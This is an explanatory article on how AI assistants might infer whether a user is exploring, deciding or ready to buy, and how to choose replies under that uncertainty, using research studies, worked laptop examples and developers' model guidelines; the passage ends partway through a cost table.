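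A language model can also estimate the stage directly from the conversation, without tables of probabilities. For example, *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) includes counselling prompts for getting a model to judge whether a patient doesn't recognise a problem, has mixed feelings about changing or is ready to act, and then to predict the patient's next state.

### What changes when people talk to an assistant

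Conversations lack much of the evidence that search researchers relied on. A results page offers separate links, and each click shows which one interested the person. An assistant may describe five laptops in one reply, and the user can rule out four of them without saying so. Dwell time is also harder to interpret, because the gap between two messages includes reading the reply, thinking, typing and possibly doing something unrelated. Longer replies also take longer to read, so gaps after replies of different lengths aren't comparable.

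Assistants also seldom find out how a decision ended. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 317 old conversations with commercial assistants and found 67 separate cases of someone looking to buy something. In 52 of them, the assistant suggested options, places to buy or what to choose under certain conditions. But users didn't say in any of the 47 follow-up messages that they had bought something, were going to, or had given up on buying. Tannenbaum works for the company that owns the data, and nobody validated the AI labels, but the result suggests that developers can't rely on later messages to show who was close to buying.

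People write to assistants in full sentences. They can say that they are "just looking", name the laptops they have ruled out, or explain what they need a laptop for.

Users can also state constraints, such as a budget or a maximum weight. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* used a language model to rate how specific people's requests for advice were and how settled their preferences seemed. More specific requests tended to come with more settled preferences, but the correlation was modest (magnitude 0.364). The model rated both from the same message, so it may have rated preferences as settled partly because the request was specific. Even someone with settled preferences may still have no shortlist.

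A message's specificity is a better guide to the user's stage than its length. About one in six requests in the study's largest collection were long but gave little information about what the person wanted, which is rare in search queries because they are usually short.

Users can also react to earlier answers, but their reactions are often hard to read. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) covers 955 conversations, 73% of which ended in a decision. Only 1.9% of responses explicitly rejected something, while 38.1% disagreed indirectly, for example by putting off an answer. A buyer who responds to a laptop suggestion with "maybe, what about the screen?" may be rejecting it.

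Approval isn't very informative about the user's stage either. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of users' thoughts during real conversations with assistants, found that explicit affirmation rose from 67% of reactions early in a conversation to 79% later on, so an affirming reaction is only about 1.2 times as likely late in a conversation as early. Users who are late in a conversation also aren't necessarily late in their task.

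Finally, an assistant may remember past conversations. Agichtein, White and colleagues (2012), in *Search, Interrupted*, noted that large purchases and travel planning can take days or weeks, and that searchers mostly had to find their place again by hand. An assistant with memory could do this for them, and would also know that a user who asks about one laptop today was comparing three on Monday.

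Memory may be especially useful when people go back to exploring, because they sometimes do so in a different chat. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight expert users of language models, seven of whom had trouble exploring alternatives within a single conversation. Some copied their work into a new chat or kept several open side by side. An assistant with access to only one of these chats could mistake a return to exploring for the start of a task.

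Few of the signals from search have had a direct test in conversation:

| Finding from search | Possible equivalent in conversation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Queries become longer and more specific after early exploration | Requests become more specific | Partly tested: specific requests go with preferences that a model rates as settled |
| Explorers' queries move away from the first one | The user keeps changing the subject | Conjecture: a decider working through a checklist may do the same |
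| Explorers and deciders click on more results than people with a target | The user asks about several options | Conjecture |
| People stay longer on some pages | The user takes longer to reply | Conjecture, and a weak signal even in search |
| People return to earlier states | The user drops a shortlist and asks for new ideas | Partly tested: expert users report exploring alternatives, but not how often they return from deciding |

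### How common each stage is

Any estimate has to start from a base rate, and there isn't a good one for assistants. The largest study of their use is a 2025 working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its title with the later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. According to the summary in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, it covers 1.5 million conversations and divides messages into three types:

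- **Asking** (49%): seeking information or advice.
- **Doing** (40%): having the assistant produce something, such as a draft, a plan or a program.
- **Expressing** (11%): anything else, usually personal reflection, exploration or play.

The working paper concludes that much of ChatGPT's value comes from supporting decisions, but none of its three types (Asking, Doing and Expressing) covers only decision support. Asking includes both someone wondering how batteries work and someone choosing between two laptops. "Exploration" under Expressing doesn't mean learning about options before a choice. Doing isn't the same as executing, since a person can ask for a table of laptops to help them decide.

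*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* does isolate decision support. The researchers looked for opening messages in which people wanted help deciding something about their own situation, such as which product to buy or what to do about a personal problem. They filtered messages by keywords and similarity, then used a language model to check those that remained. They found 16,447 such messages (0.93%) among 1,768,604 English messages from public chat logs.

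This estimate is probably too low. When the researchers checked samples of rejected messages, 0.4% to 1.6% were requests for advice. If the same was true of all rejected messages, the real share was between about 1.3% and 2.5%. They also counted only the first message of each conversation, so they would have missed anyone who began with a factual question and asked for a recommendation later.

Even this count combines exploring with deciding. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a quiet laptop with at least 16 GB of memory and a 14-inch screen. In another, a user asks for any suggestion because they aren't sure what they need. Both requests are for decision support, but neither user names a particular laptop, so both users may be exploring.

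Base rates also differ between services. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified the opening messages of 9,092 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based assistant. About 44% wanted a task done, 36% wanted to socialise and 21% wanted information, explanations or ideas. The categories don't match ChatGPT's exactly, but the share who wanted to socialise is far above ChatGPT's 11% for Expressing. A system that used ChatGPT's base rates on Agnes would probably start with inaccurate estimates of what users want.

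Rates from search engines may not apply to assistants either. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) followed the same people across search, browsing and assistants for two months. They tended to search at the beginning of a series of activities and use assistants later. People might therefore come to an assistant with some options already in mind. But the researchers had only the times and types of events, not what people wrote, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was closer to a choice.

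It is also hard to tell from a conversation's topic how close a user is to buying. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), a study of a travel platform, users placed orders both before and after asking about attractions. The topic was a clearer sign for customer support, where most orders came before the chat.

### Following a request as it changes

Three papers from 2026 are related to tracking a user's progress, but none tests whether systems can identify the task stage. Tack and colleagues, and a later study of hidden goals, test whether models can work out the content of a request. Li and colleagues measure changes between broad kinds of use.

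Tack and colleagues started with problems that have checkable answers and spread each one over a conversation. Their simulated user could reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one or switch to a related task. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or move on to booking a table. In the main test, the user made each kind of change twice, and the final request was the same as the original problem. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did worse on all four types of problem:

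| Type of problem | Correct when given all at once | Correct after six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Difficult web searches | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Software repairs | 86.0% | 80.0% |

Most of the drop in mathematics scores came from users switching tasks. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details, 97.0% when they only revised them and 87.5% when they only switched tasks.

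After each message, the researchers also asked an older model, GPT 5.1, to state what the user currently wanted. It sometimes misidentified the request itself. It was right 98% of the time with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but 82% with two switches.

Losing track of the request explained only some of the errors. When the researchers restated the full current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it achieved without a conversation. Some other failures had little to do with intent. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software repairs, and the researchers report that it easily used up its limit on tool calls.

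Moving from finding a restaurant to booking one looks like a move from deciding to executing, but the simulated user announces the change and can't switch until they have fully specified the current task. Real users can change stage without saying so, and the same request can come from any stage, as with Maya's question about Madeira in October.

Li and colleagues studied real users instead. In December 2025, they randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes to a warm, sociable version of the assistant or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. They classified each of the user's messages as task execution, socialising or knowledge exploration, then measured how varied the messages were. Their measure, intent entropy, is

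H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the three kinds of message, and a kind that doesn't occur adds nothing. H is 0 if all the messages are of one kind and 1 if the three kinds are equally common. For example, eight messages seeking knowledge and two requesting tasks give an H of about 0.46.

Entropy ignores order, so the researchers added two measures of how users moved between kinds of message. Continuation probability is the share of consecutive message pairs in which both messages are the same kind. Transition entropy measures how varied the moves are across all nine possible pairs of kinds.

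The warm version increased the number of exchanges by 24.2% and intent entropy by 5.8%. Its effect on the first session depended on how people began. Transition entropy rose by 11.8% among those who started by socialising, and continuation probability rose by 12.8% among those who started by seeking knowledge, although the evidence for the latter increase was weaker (p < 0.1).

These measures can't detect a change of stage. Someone could learn what kinds of laptop exist, compare three and ask which shop sells the one they prefer, and every message might count as knowledge exploration. The entropy would then be 0 and the continuation probability 1. But the experiment does suggest a difficulty for stage models, because if an assistant's tone affects how users move between kinds of request, it may also affect how they move between stages. Probabilities learned from one assistant might therefore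 not work for another.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models could find goals a user had left out. They generated 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or controlling rovers, and removed one to five of the user's goals from each. The models also saw the plan the user expected, which gave clues to the missing goals. No model asked a question unless told to.

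When the researchers told the models to ask questions, another language model played the user and answered. The results were mixed. With one wording of the prompt, the share of block-stacking problems in which Google's Gemma identified every goal rose from 13% to 42%. Alibaba's Qwen got worse on the rover problems, falling from 52% to 37%. One likely reason is that Qwen more often added goals the user didn't have, doing so in 5% of its answers to rover problems before asking and 34% afterwards. The simulated user was also unreliable, sometimes giving wrong information or simply listing the goals.

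In these problems, the user has a complete set of goals from the start and the model only has to find them, as with a person who has decided but explains badly. Someone who is exploring may not have a hidden preference to find. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) addresses this case with simulated users who become aware of some preferences during the conversation.

### Real customers and simulated ones

The closest thing to a study of stage in conversation comes from sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. A language model labelled customers' messages as exploring, engaging, considering, deciding or resisting. Its input was only the conversation up to that message, as an assistant's would be.

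Chen tested whether simulated customers behave like real ones. At up to three points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared its label with that of the real message. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding), the simulated messages scored an average of 0.09 points higher than the real ones for people who eventually paid and 0.40 points higher for people who didn't. Among people who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages were labeled resisting, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Many real customers said they were busy or not interested, while the simulated ones asked about the price.

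This doesn't show the labels were right. The same model labelled the real and simulated messages, so many of its errors would cancel out in the comparison. Nobody asked the customers what stage they were at. The result held when Chen labelled the messages with a different model, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

The finding still matters for stage estimators, because training data from simulated buyers would include too many people moving towards a choice and too few losing interest. The three stages of exploring, deciding and executing also leave out giving up, so an estimator limited to them would assign one even to a person who no longer wants a laptop.

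### A laptop conversation in five turns

The following example applies a hidden Markov model to an invented conversation. All the probabilities are illustrative. Suppose that people who ask an assistant about laptops start out exploring 50% of the time, deciding 35% and executing 15%, and that they change stage between messages at these rates:

| Stage at the last message | Exploring next | Deciding next | Executing next |
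|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Deciding | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Executing | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Sam first asks which laptop to get. He adds that it is for college, that he has $900 and that he will have to carry it all day, and asks what to look for. After some reading, he says he has narrowed it to two models and asks which has the longer battery life. He then discovers that neither can run a program his course requires, so he asks what else there is. The assistant suggests several laptops, and Sam asks whether one of them, model C, is any good.

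The middle columns show how likely each kind of message is at each stage, and the last three show the updated estimate. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Turn | Message | If exploring | If deciding | If executing | Exploring | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a recommendation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| 2 | Gives constraints and asks what to look for | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 82% | 18% | 1% |
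| 3 | Compares two named models | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| 4 | Rules out both and asks for others | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 5 | Asks if one model is any good | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 55% | 39% | 5% |

In the second turn, Sam's constraints make him sound more settled, but he is asking for criteria, which is typical of exploring, so the chance that he is exploring rises. A system that treated every constraint as a step towards a decision would have wrongly lowered it.

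Messages like the third are much more common among deciders, so the estimated probability that Sam is deciding rises sharply. It stays below 100% because Sam could be comparing the two models only to learn how long a laptop battery usually lasts.

Sam's return to exploring shows why the model has to allow for users returning to an earlier stage. Before his fourth message, the model puts the chance that he is exploring at 23%, mostly because deciders sometimes go back to exploring. The message is about eight times as likely from an explorer as from a decider, which raises the estimate to 74%. If deciders could only keep deciding (85%) or start executing (15%), the estimate would be 53%. Nearly all of that would come from the possibility that Sam had still been exploring at turn three, so the model would be reinterpreting his shortlist as part of exploring instead of detecting that he had dropped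 it.

Suppose Sam had asked for other laptops in a new chat, and the assistant had no memory of the first one. Starting from the original base rates, it would put the chance of exploring at 91%. This is closer to the truth than 74%, but the assistant wouldn't know which two laptops Sam had ruled out, or why, and might well recommend one of them. Memory can therefore improve a reply even when it makes the estimate of the stage slightly worse.

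The fifth message is the hardest to interpret. Sam might be asking what kind of laptop model C is, weighing it against another from the list, or checking for problems before he buys it. His wording favours deciding over exploring by only 4 to 3, which isn't enough to outweigh the previous estimate. The estimate of Sam's stage is less certain after five messages than it was after three.

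## Choosing a reply when the stage is uncertain

After Sam's fifth message, the model estimated a 55% chance that he was exploring and a 39% chance that he was deciding. In choosing a reply, the assistant should consider how bad each mistake would be as well as which stage is more likely. An unneeded overview wastes a minute of the user's time, while a premature recommendation may leave them with the wrong laptop.

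### Four possible replies

Suppose someone opens a conversation with "which laptop should I get?" An assistant could reply in at least four ways:

| Reply | What it might contain | If the person is exploring | If the person is deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | The main kinds of laptop and what drives the price | Gives them what they need | Repeats what they know |
| Recommendation | One model and the reasons for it | They can't judge it, and may buy it anyway | Helps them commit |
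| Clarifying question | "Do you already have some models in mind?" | Delays the overview | Delays the recommendation |
| Contrasting options | A light laptop, a fast one and a cheap one, with the drawback of each | Shows them which features compete | Gives them something to compare with their shortlist |

Offering a few contrasting options is a compromise. Someone who is exploring can learn from three well-chosen laptops that there are trade-offs between weight, speed and price, although they learn less than from a full overview. Someone who is deciding might recognise a model from their shortlist, or reply that they are choosing between two others. The options have to differ in ways that matter to a buyer, because an explorer would learn very little from three light laptops at similar prices.

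Kuhlthau found that early reading often makes people less certain, so a long overview can do harm even when an overview is the right reply.

### How sure to be before recommending

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999) describes a standard way to make this choice. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

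Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The utility is a number for how good the result is for the user. The expected utility of acting, or of not acting, is the average of its utilities, weighted by how likely the user is to want each thing. The program should act when acting has the higher expected utility.

The same reasoning works for the laptop question. Let p be the probability that the person is deciding, and assume for now that otherwise they are exploring. Let c₁ be the cost of recommending a laptop to someone who is exploring, and c₂ the cost of giving an overview to someone who is deciding. Each cost is how much worse the wrong reply is than the right one, so the right reply costs nothing. Then

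expected cost of recommending = (1 − p) × c₁

expected cost of an overview = p × c₂

Recommending is better when (1 − p) × c₁ is less than p × c₂. Adding p × c₁ to both sides turns this into c₁ < p × (c₁ + c₂), so the assistant should recommend when

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose a premature recommendation is three times as bad as an unnecessary overview, so that c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 1. These losses are illustrative, like all those in this section. The threshold is then 0.75. At p = 0.6, the expected loss is 1.2 for a recommendation and 0.6 for an overview, so the assistant should give an overview even though the person is probably deciding.

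The threshold depends on the situation. If the shop offers free returns, a bad recommendation may be no worse than an unneeded overview, and the threshold falls to 0.5. Horvitz gives similar examples. Interrupting someone who is absorbed in another task does more harm, so the program should be surer before it acts. Failing to help someone in a hurry also does more harm, so the program should act sooner. Urgency is a poor clue to a person's stage, but it can still change the best reply. If a student needs a laptop by tonight and the harm from an unneeded overview rises from 1 to 2, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.6, even though the probability that they are deciding stays the same.

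The derivation is sound, but its usefulness depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Horvitz didn't test whether LookOut's thresholds left people better off than simpler rules would have. The program had default utilities, and users could change these or set the thresholds directly. Developers of assistants could estimate how bad each kind of mistake is from what happens after it, and use the same estimates to score a program that predicts the stage.

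### When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Horvitz treats asking as a third action with its own expected utility. A question is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than doing the right thing immediately, so asking tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action is neither high nor low.

Suppose a question always reveals the person's stage but carries a loss of 0.4 for the delay and the effort of answering. Its expected loss is 0.4 whatever the value of p. An overview has a lower expected loss when p is below 0.4. A recommendation has a lower expected loss when 3 × (1 − p) is below 0.4, which means p is above about 0.87. Between 0.4 and 0.87, the assistant should ask.

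Now suppose that only half of users can answer. The others have spent effort on the question, and the assistant still has to guess. If m is the expected cost of the better guess, asking costs

0.4 + 0.5 × m

This is less than m only if m is more than 0.8. But m is at most 0.75, its value at the threshold, where the assistant is least sure which reply to give, so asking is never worthwhile. If the other values stayed the same, more than 53% of people (0.4 / 0.75) would have to be able to answer before the question was worth asking at any value of p.

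This calculation assumes that a failure to answer reveals nothing about the person's stage. But if everyone who is deciding can name the models they have in mind and nobody who is exploring can, "I don't know" is as informative as a list of names. A question about the person's stage is much more likely to be informative whatever the reply than a question about their preferences. Almost anyone can say whether they have a shortlist, but someone who hasn't thought about screens may be unable to answer "what kind of screen would you like?" whether or not they have one.

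### Replying to Sam

Contrasting options can be added to the same calculation. Suppose they cost an explorer 0.3, because they are less complete than an overview, and a decider 0.5, because they don't settle the choice. Their expected cost is then 0.3 + 0.2 × p. The table applies all four costs to Sam's five messages, leaving aside the small chance that he is executing and assuming that he can answer a question:

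| Turn | Chance of deciding | Overview | Recommendation | Question | Contrasting options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | **0.32** | 2.05 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.18 | **0.18** | 2.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 | **0.40** | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.24 | **0.24** | 2.27 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.75 | 0.40 | **0.38** |

At turn five, the expected penalties for the overview, the question and the options are so close that small changes in the invented penalties would reorder them. The recommendation's expected penalty is more than four times as high as any of these. When the stage is this uncertain, avoiding a premature recommendation matters much more than choosing the best of the other replies.

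The table also treats every message as if it were "which laptop should I get?", which is a mistake at turn three. Sam had asked which of two models has the longer battery life. The assistant should tell him, since he needs the answer whether he is exploring or deciding. It can then say which one it would choose, or ask what else matters to him.

At turn five, Sam asked whether model C was any good. A reply with contrasting options might tell him that C is light and its battery lasts all day, that another laptop on the list is faster but heavier, and that a third is cheaper but has a dim screen. This would show him what he would give up with each choice if he is still exploring, and if he is deciding, it would answer his question about C and give him two alternatives to compare it with.

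LookOut made a similar compromise. When it couldn't determine the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because a rough but correct start is useful and leaves the user nothing to undo.

### Two ways to train an assistant for unclear requests

Developers can also train a model to handle unclear requests without giving it explicit thresholds. Most training rewards each reply separately, which favours replies that look complete, even if the model had to guess what the user wanted.

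*CollabLLM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply based on the conversations that could follow it. A program simulates these conversations and scores each one by how well it serves the user's goal. The average score is the reply's "multiturn-aware reward". Asking a laptop buyer "What will you use it for?" gives the buyer no information, but the question gets a high reward if the simulated conversations tend to end with a more suitable laptop.

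This is a good argument for clarifying questions when the user has a goal and hasn't fully explained it. *DiscoverLLM* deals with unformed intents, which are preferences that people don't yet have or can't yet state. In its opening example, someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets one in a neutral, formal tone that feels wrong, but they can't say why. When the assistant asks what tone they want, they don't know. They find a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down version too distant. They realise only after several more attempts that they want something emotionally restrained but personally revealing.

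The researchers built a simulated user with preferences arranged in a tree, from general to specific. For instance, a user might start by knowing only that they want a poem with an animal in it. Under "an animal" is "a pet", and under "a pet" are "a cat" and "indoors". The user can't ask for a cat until they discover that they want one, and they must first discover that they want a pet.

A reply can help a user discover a preference by asking about it specifically or by including it in a draft. A user who hasn't yet realized they want a cat can't answer "What type of pet?" but can answer "Would you like it to be a cat?" Showing several options that are close but wrong can also move a preference from undiscovered to "emerging", when the user can only hint at it, and then to discovered.

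A reply earns one point for each preference it reveals and loses up to one point if it is too long. The researchers used this reward to train two small open models with about eight billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They wanted the models to offer options or ask questions while a user's preferences were vague, and to converge on a single draft as the preferences became clear.

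Diverging suits someone who is exploring, and converging suits someone who has made up their mind. But refining one draft can also help people discover what they want, because they may not think about details until they see them. The model that revealed the most preferences in creative writing mixed diverging and converging throughout. Plain Qwen converged on all three turns in 91% of the three-turn stretches the researchers examined. One early version of DiscoverLLM had the opposite fault and diverged on all three turns in 43% of them.

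This seems to conflict with a high penalty for recommending too early, but the penalty probably varies by task. People can reject a bad draft of a poem in seconds, so even a user who is exploring loses little from a wrong guess. Reducing the penalty from 3 to 0.5 would lower the threshold for committing to one answer from 0.75 to 0.33.

### How well DiscoverLLM worked

The researchers tested the models on stories, articles and simple drawings, with 100 existing works of each kind. A language model turned each work into a tree of preferences, and another played the user for five turns. The scores below are the percentage of preferences the models revealed, leaving out those that every model revealed and those that none did:

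| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, instructed to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM, based on Llama | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM, based on Llama | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, instructed to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
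| DiscoverLLM, based on Qwen | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

DiscoverLLM did best in most cases, usually with shorter replies. It did no better than plain Llama in technical writing, apparently because it varied parts of the articles that should follow a convention. With every model, the finished works met fewer than 40% of the simulated users' most specific preferences, even after the researchers excluded those that no model met.

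CollabLLM did slightly worse than the Llama model it was based on. The researchers attributed this to its asking clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Instructing Llama to help users discover what they wanted backfired for the same reason, but the same instruction made Qwen offer concrete options, which usually helped.

The researchers designed the users to be unable to answer open questions, so this isn't a neutral comparison of questions and options. It shows that questions fail with people like that, but not how common such people are. DiscoverLLM also matched or beat the other models in two tests of clarification, one of which used CollabLLM's simulated user. Learning to offer options therefore doesn't seem to have made it worse with users who know what they want.

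The researchers also took versions of DiscoverLLM trained on creative writing and tested them on other tasks, including travel plans and website components. The best version revealed 54.6% of preferences, compared with 48.8% for the best alternative. However, the test used only 50 works, and its travellers were simulated, so they had no money at stake.

The test with real people had 75 participants, recruited online. Each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with plain Qwen, the instructed version or DiscoverLLM, exchanging at least eight turns with it, and then rated the interaction from 1 to 10. DiscoverLLM received a rating of 8 or more from 84% of its users, plain Qwen from 80% and the instructed version from 72%. These percentages would fit three groups of 25, in which case DiscoverLLM got such a rating from one more person than plain Qwen did (21 versus 20).

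Other results were more favourable to DiscoverLLM. Its users were already satisfied by the third turn, whereas the other groups started lower and needed more exchanges to catch up. Participants' comments also support combining options with drafts. They found that plain Qwen followed commands reliably but repeated itself. The instructed version gave them ideas, but some felt it wasted time before starting the work. They praised DiscoverLLM's suggestions, although some found the options overwhelming or too alike, and it sometimes changed more than they had asked.

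None of the participants used CollabLLM, so the study doesn't show whether real people do better with options than with a model trained to ask questions.

### Preferences that change

Once DiscoverLLM's simulated users discover a preference, they keep it until the end of the conversation. To see how realistic this was, the researchers read all 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four (5.3%).

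That is reassuring for short writing tasks, which took people about 15 minutes on average, but we can infer much less from it about buying a laptop or planning a holiday. Maya went back to exploring because of price, and Sam because of software. Neither concern applies to a poem, so its writer has fewer reasons to start again. People planning a holiday also have days or weeks to change their minds.

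DiscoverLLM's simulated users also learn only from the assistant. Real people read reviews and talk to friends between messages, so they may come back with preferences the assistant didn't help form. A model trained on the simulated users could treat these new preferences as details it had missed earlier.

A more basic assumption is that the simulated user's preferences already exist. The assistant can reveal only what the user was already inclined to want, and can't steer them towards anything new. The researchers acknowledge that real people may start with no direction and form their preferences entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence.

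### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have also published guidance on how far a model should go beyond a user's words. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec also aims to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Those three abilities happen to match what people need when exploring, deciding and executing.

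*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the previous one. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities if it can, which is also the reason for offering contrasting options. It should check with the user if it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or if there is a new opportunity they might want. It should also use what it knows from earlier conversations, without generalising too far or overriding the details of the current request. For example, an assistant that remembers Sam's shortlist from Monday should still offer new ideas if he asks for them on Friday.

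The Spec also limits how far an assistant should act on its guesses. It warns against an assistant that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The assistant can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's choice as a choice the user has made. If it is 90% sure Sam will end up with model C, it can recommend that laptop and explain why, but it shouldn't order it, or hide the alternatives because it expects him to reject them.

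An earlier version was closer to Horvitz's approach. OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depended on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. For example, an assistant that misunderstood a request to clean up a desktop could delete every file. A question is a minor inconvenience compared with that mistake, so it is worth asking even when the assistant is fairly confident.

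Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for Claude models. It distinguishes a person's immediate desires, or what they are asking for, from their final goals, the deeper aims behind the request. A student might ask for the name of a laptop because they want one that lasts until they graduate. Knowing both the request and the goal doesn't reveal whether the student is ready to choose. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make.

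Both companies therefore want their models to look beyond the literal request and leave the choice to the user. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more about character and virtue. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases, such as a request that could equally well come from someone exploring or deciding.

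These documents describe the companies' aims. *OpenAI’s Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. In Sikes and Sreedharan's planning problems, no model asked about missing goals until the researchers told it to, so it would be unwise to assume that an assistant asks whenever it should.

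### Why not just ask?

One objection to estimating a user's stage is that the assistant could ask, or give users a control to set it. A shop's assistant could show three buttons labelled "See what's available", "Help me choose" and "Find a specific model". Users would get the reply they wanted, and the assistant would not have to guess their intentions from their behaviour.

Searchers generally label their own sessions better than outsiders do, and a button takes less effort than a written answer. If a button lowered the penalty for asking from 0.4 to 0.1, and everyone could use it, asking would be the best choice for any p between 0.10 and 0.97.

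LookOut gave users this kind of control by letting them click an icon to start it or turn off its automatic help. Horvitz considered this necessary because a program's guesses will sometimes be wrong.

But a control can't entirely replace estimating the user's stage. Marchionini noted that searchers often won't take an extra step to help a system, so the assistant still needs a reply for users who ignore the buttons. People also change stage without thinking to change a setting. Sam went from exploring to deciding and back within four messages. If "Help me choose" stayed on, the assistant might keep comparing laptops that Sam had already rejected.

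The assistant can spare the user much of the trouble of answering a question by replying first. It could give a short overview and end with "If you already have a shortlist, tell me which models are on it and I'll compare them." A user who is exploring can ignore the last sentence, while one who is deciding loses a few seconds of reading but learns how to get a better reply. Replying first is a better default than stopping to ask, except when a wrong first reply would do real damage.

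### Whether options shape what people want

A more difficult objection is that offering options may create the preferences it is supposed to reveal. Suppose an assistant shows someone a light laptop, a fast one and a cheap one, and they choose the light one. They may have cared about weight all along without realising it, or they may care about it now because the assistant mentioned it, and would have cared about repairability if the assistant had mentioned that instead.

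DiscoverLLM's tests can't distinguish between a model revealing a preference the user already had and giving the user a new one. The simulated users' preferences are set before the conversation starts, so every preference the model reveals is a real discovery by design. The participants in the writing study had no predefined list of preferences. Some of them felt that the model had anticipated what they were thinking, but they might have felt the same if it had given them the idea.

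The objection applies to the other replies too. An overview has to leave some criteria out, and asking "how light does it need to be?" suggests that weight is important. A single recommendation may influence people most, since it gives them nothing to compare it with. *DiscoverLLM* cites earlier research showing that people struggle to move away from a complete, polished result once an AI model has produced it. An assistant that refused to offer options would therefore still influence people, sometimes in ways that are harder to notice.

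But a small set of contrasting options can look like the full range of choices. DiscoverLLM's options were often too similar to help the simulated users, and some participants noticed this too. An assistant can reduce the problem by naming the criterion that separates the options, mentioning a criterion it has left out, and making it easy to reject all the options. It could tell Sam that it hasn't considered how easy each laptop is to repair.

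An experiment could measure how strong the influence is. Researchers could randomly assign people who are exploring to see options that differ either in weight and speed or in price and repairability, then ask everyone which features matter most to them. If the groups gave different answers, the options would have influenced them. To find out whether the influence lasted, the researchers could show each group the other group's options and ask again. People who had discovered something they already cared about should mostly keep their answer, while those who had only picked from the options they were shown would be more likely to change it.

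## Measuring the cost of a misreading

The losses in the laptop examples so far were invented. Developers need to measure how misreadings affect people to set a real assistant's thresholds or to tell whether a new version is better.

Evaluators have three things to measure: whether the assistant identified the person's stage, whether its reply suited that stage, and whether the person ended up better off. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. An assistant might correctly conclude that Sam is exploring, then describe three nearly identical laptops. It might also wrongly conclude that he is deciding, but still offer contrasting options that suit him. A test that checked only the inferred stage would pass the first reply and fail the second. Even a reply that suits his stage could misstate a laptop's battery life and lead him to buy one that runs out of power before his last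 class.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Even for labels, accuracy is a poor summary. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 600 people are deciding and 400 are exploring. As before, taking an explorer for a decider costs 3, and taking a decider for an explorer costs 1. The table compares two invented systems with two that always give the same answer:

| System | Explorers taken for deciders | Deciders taken for explorers | Accuracy | Total cost |
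|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 150 | 80% | 300 |
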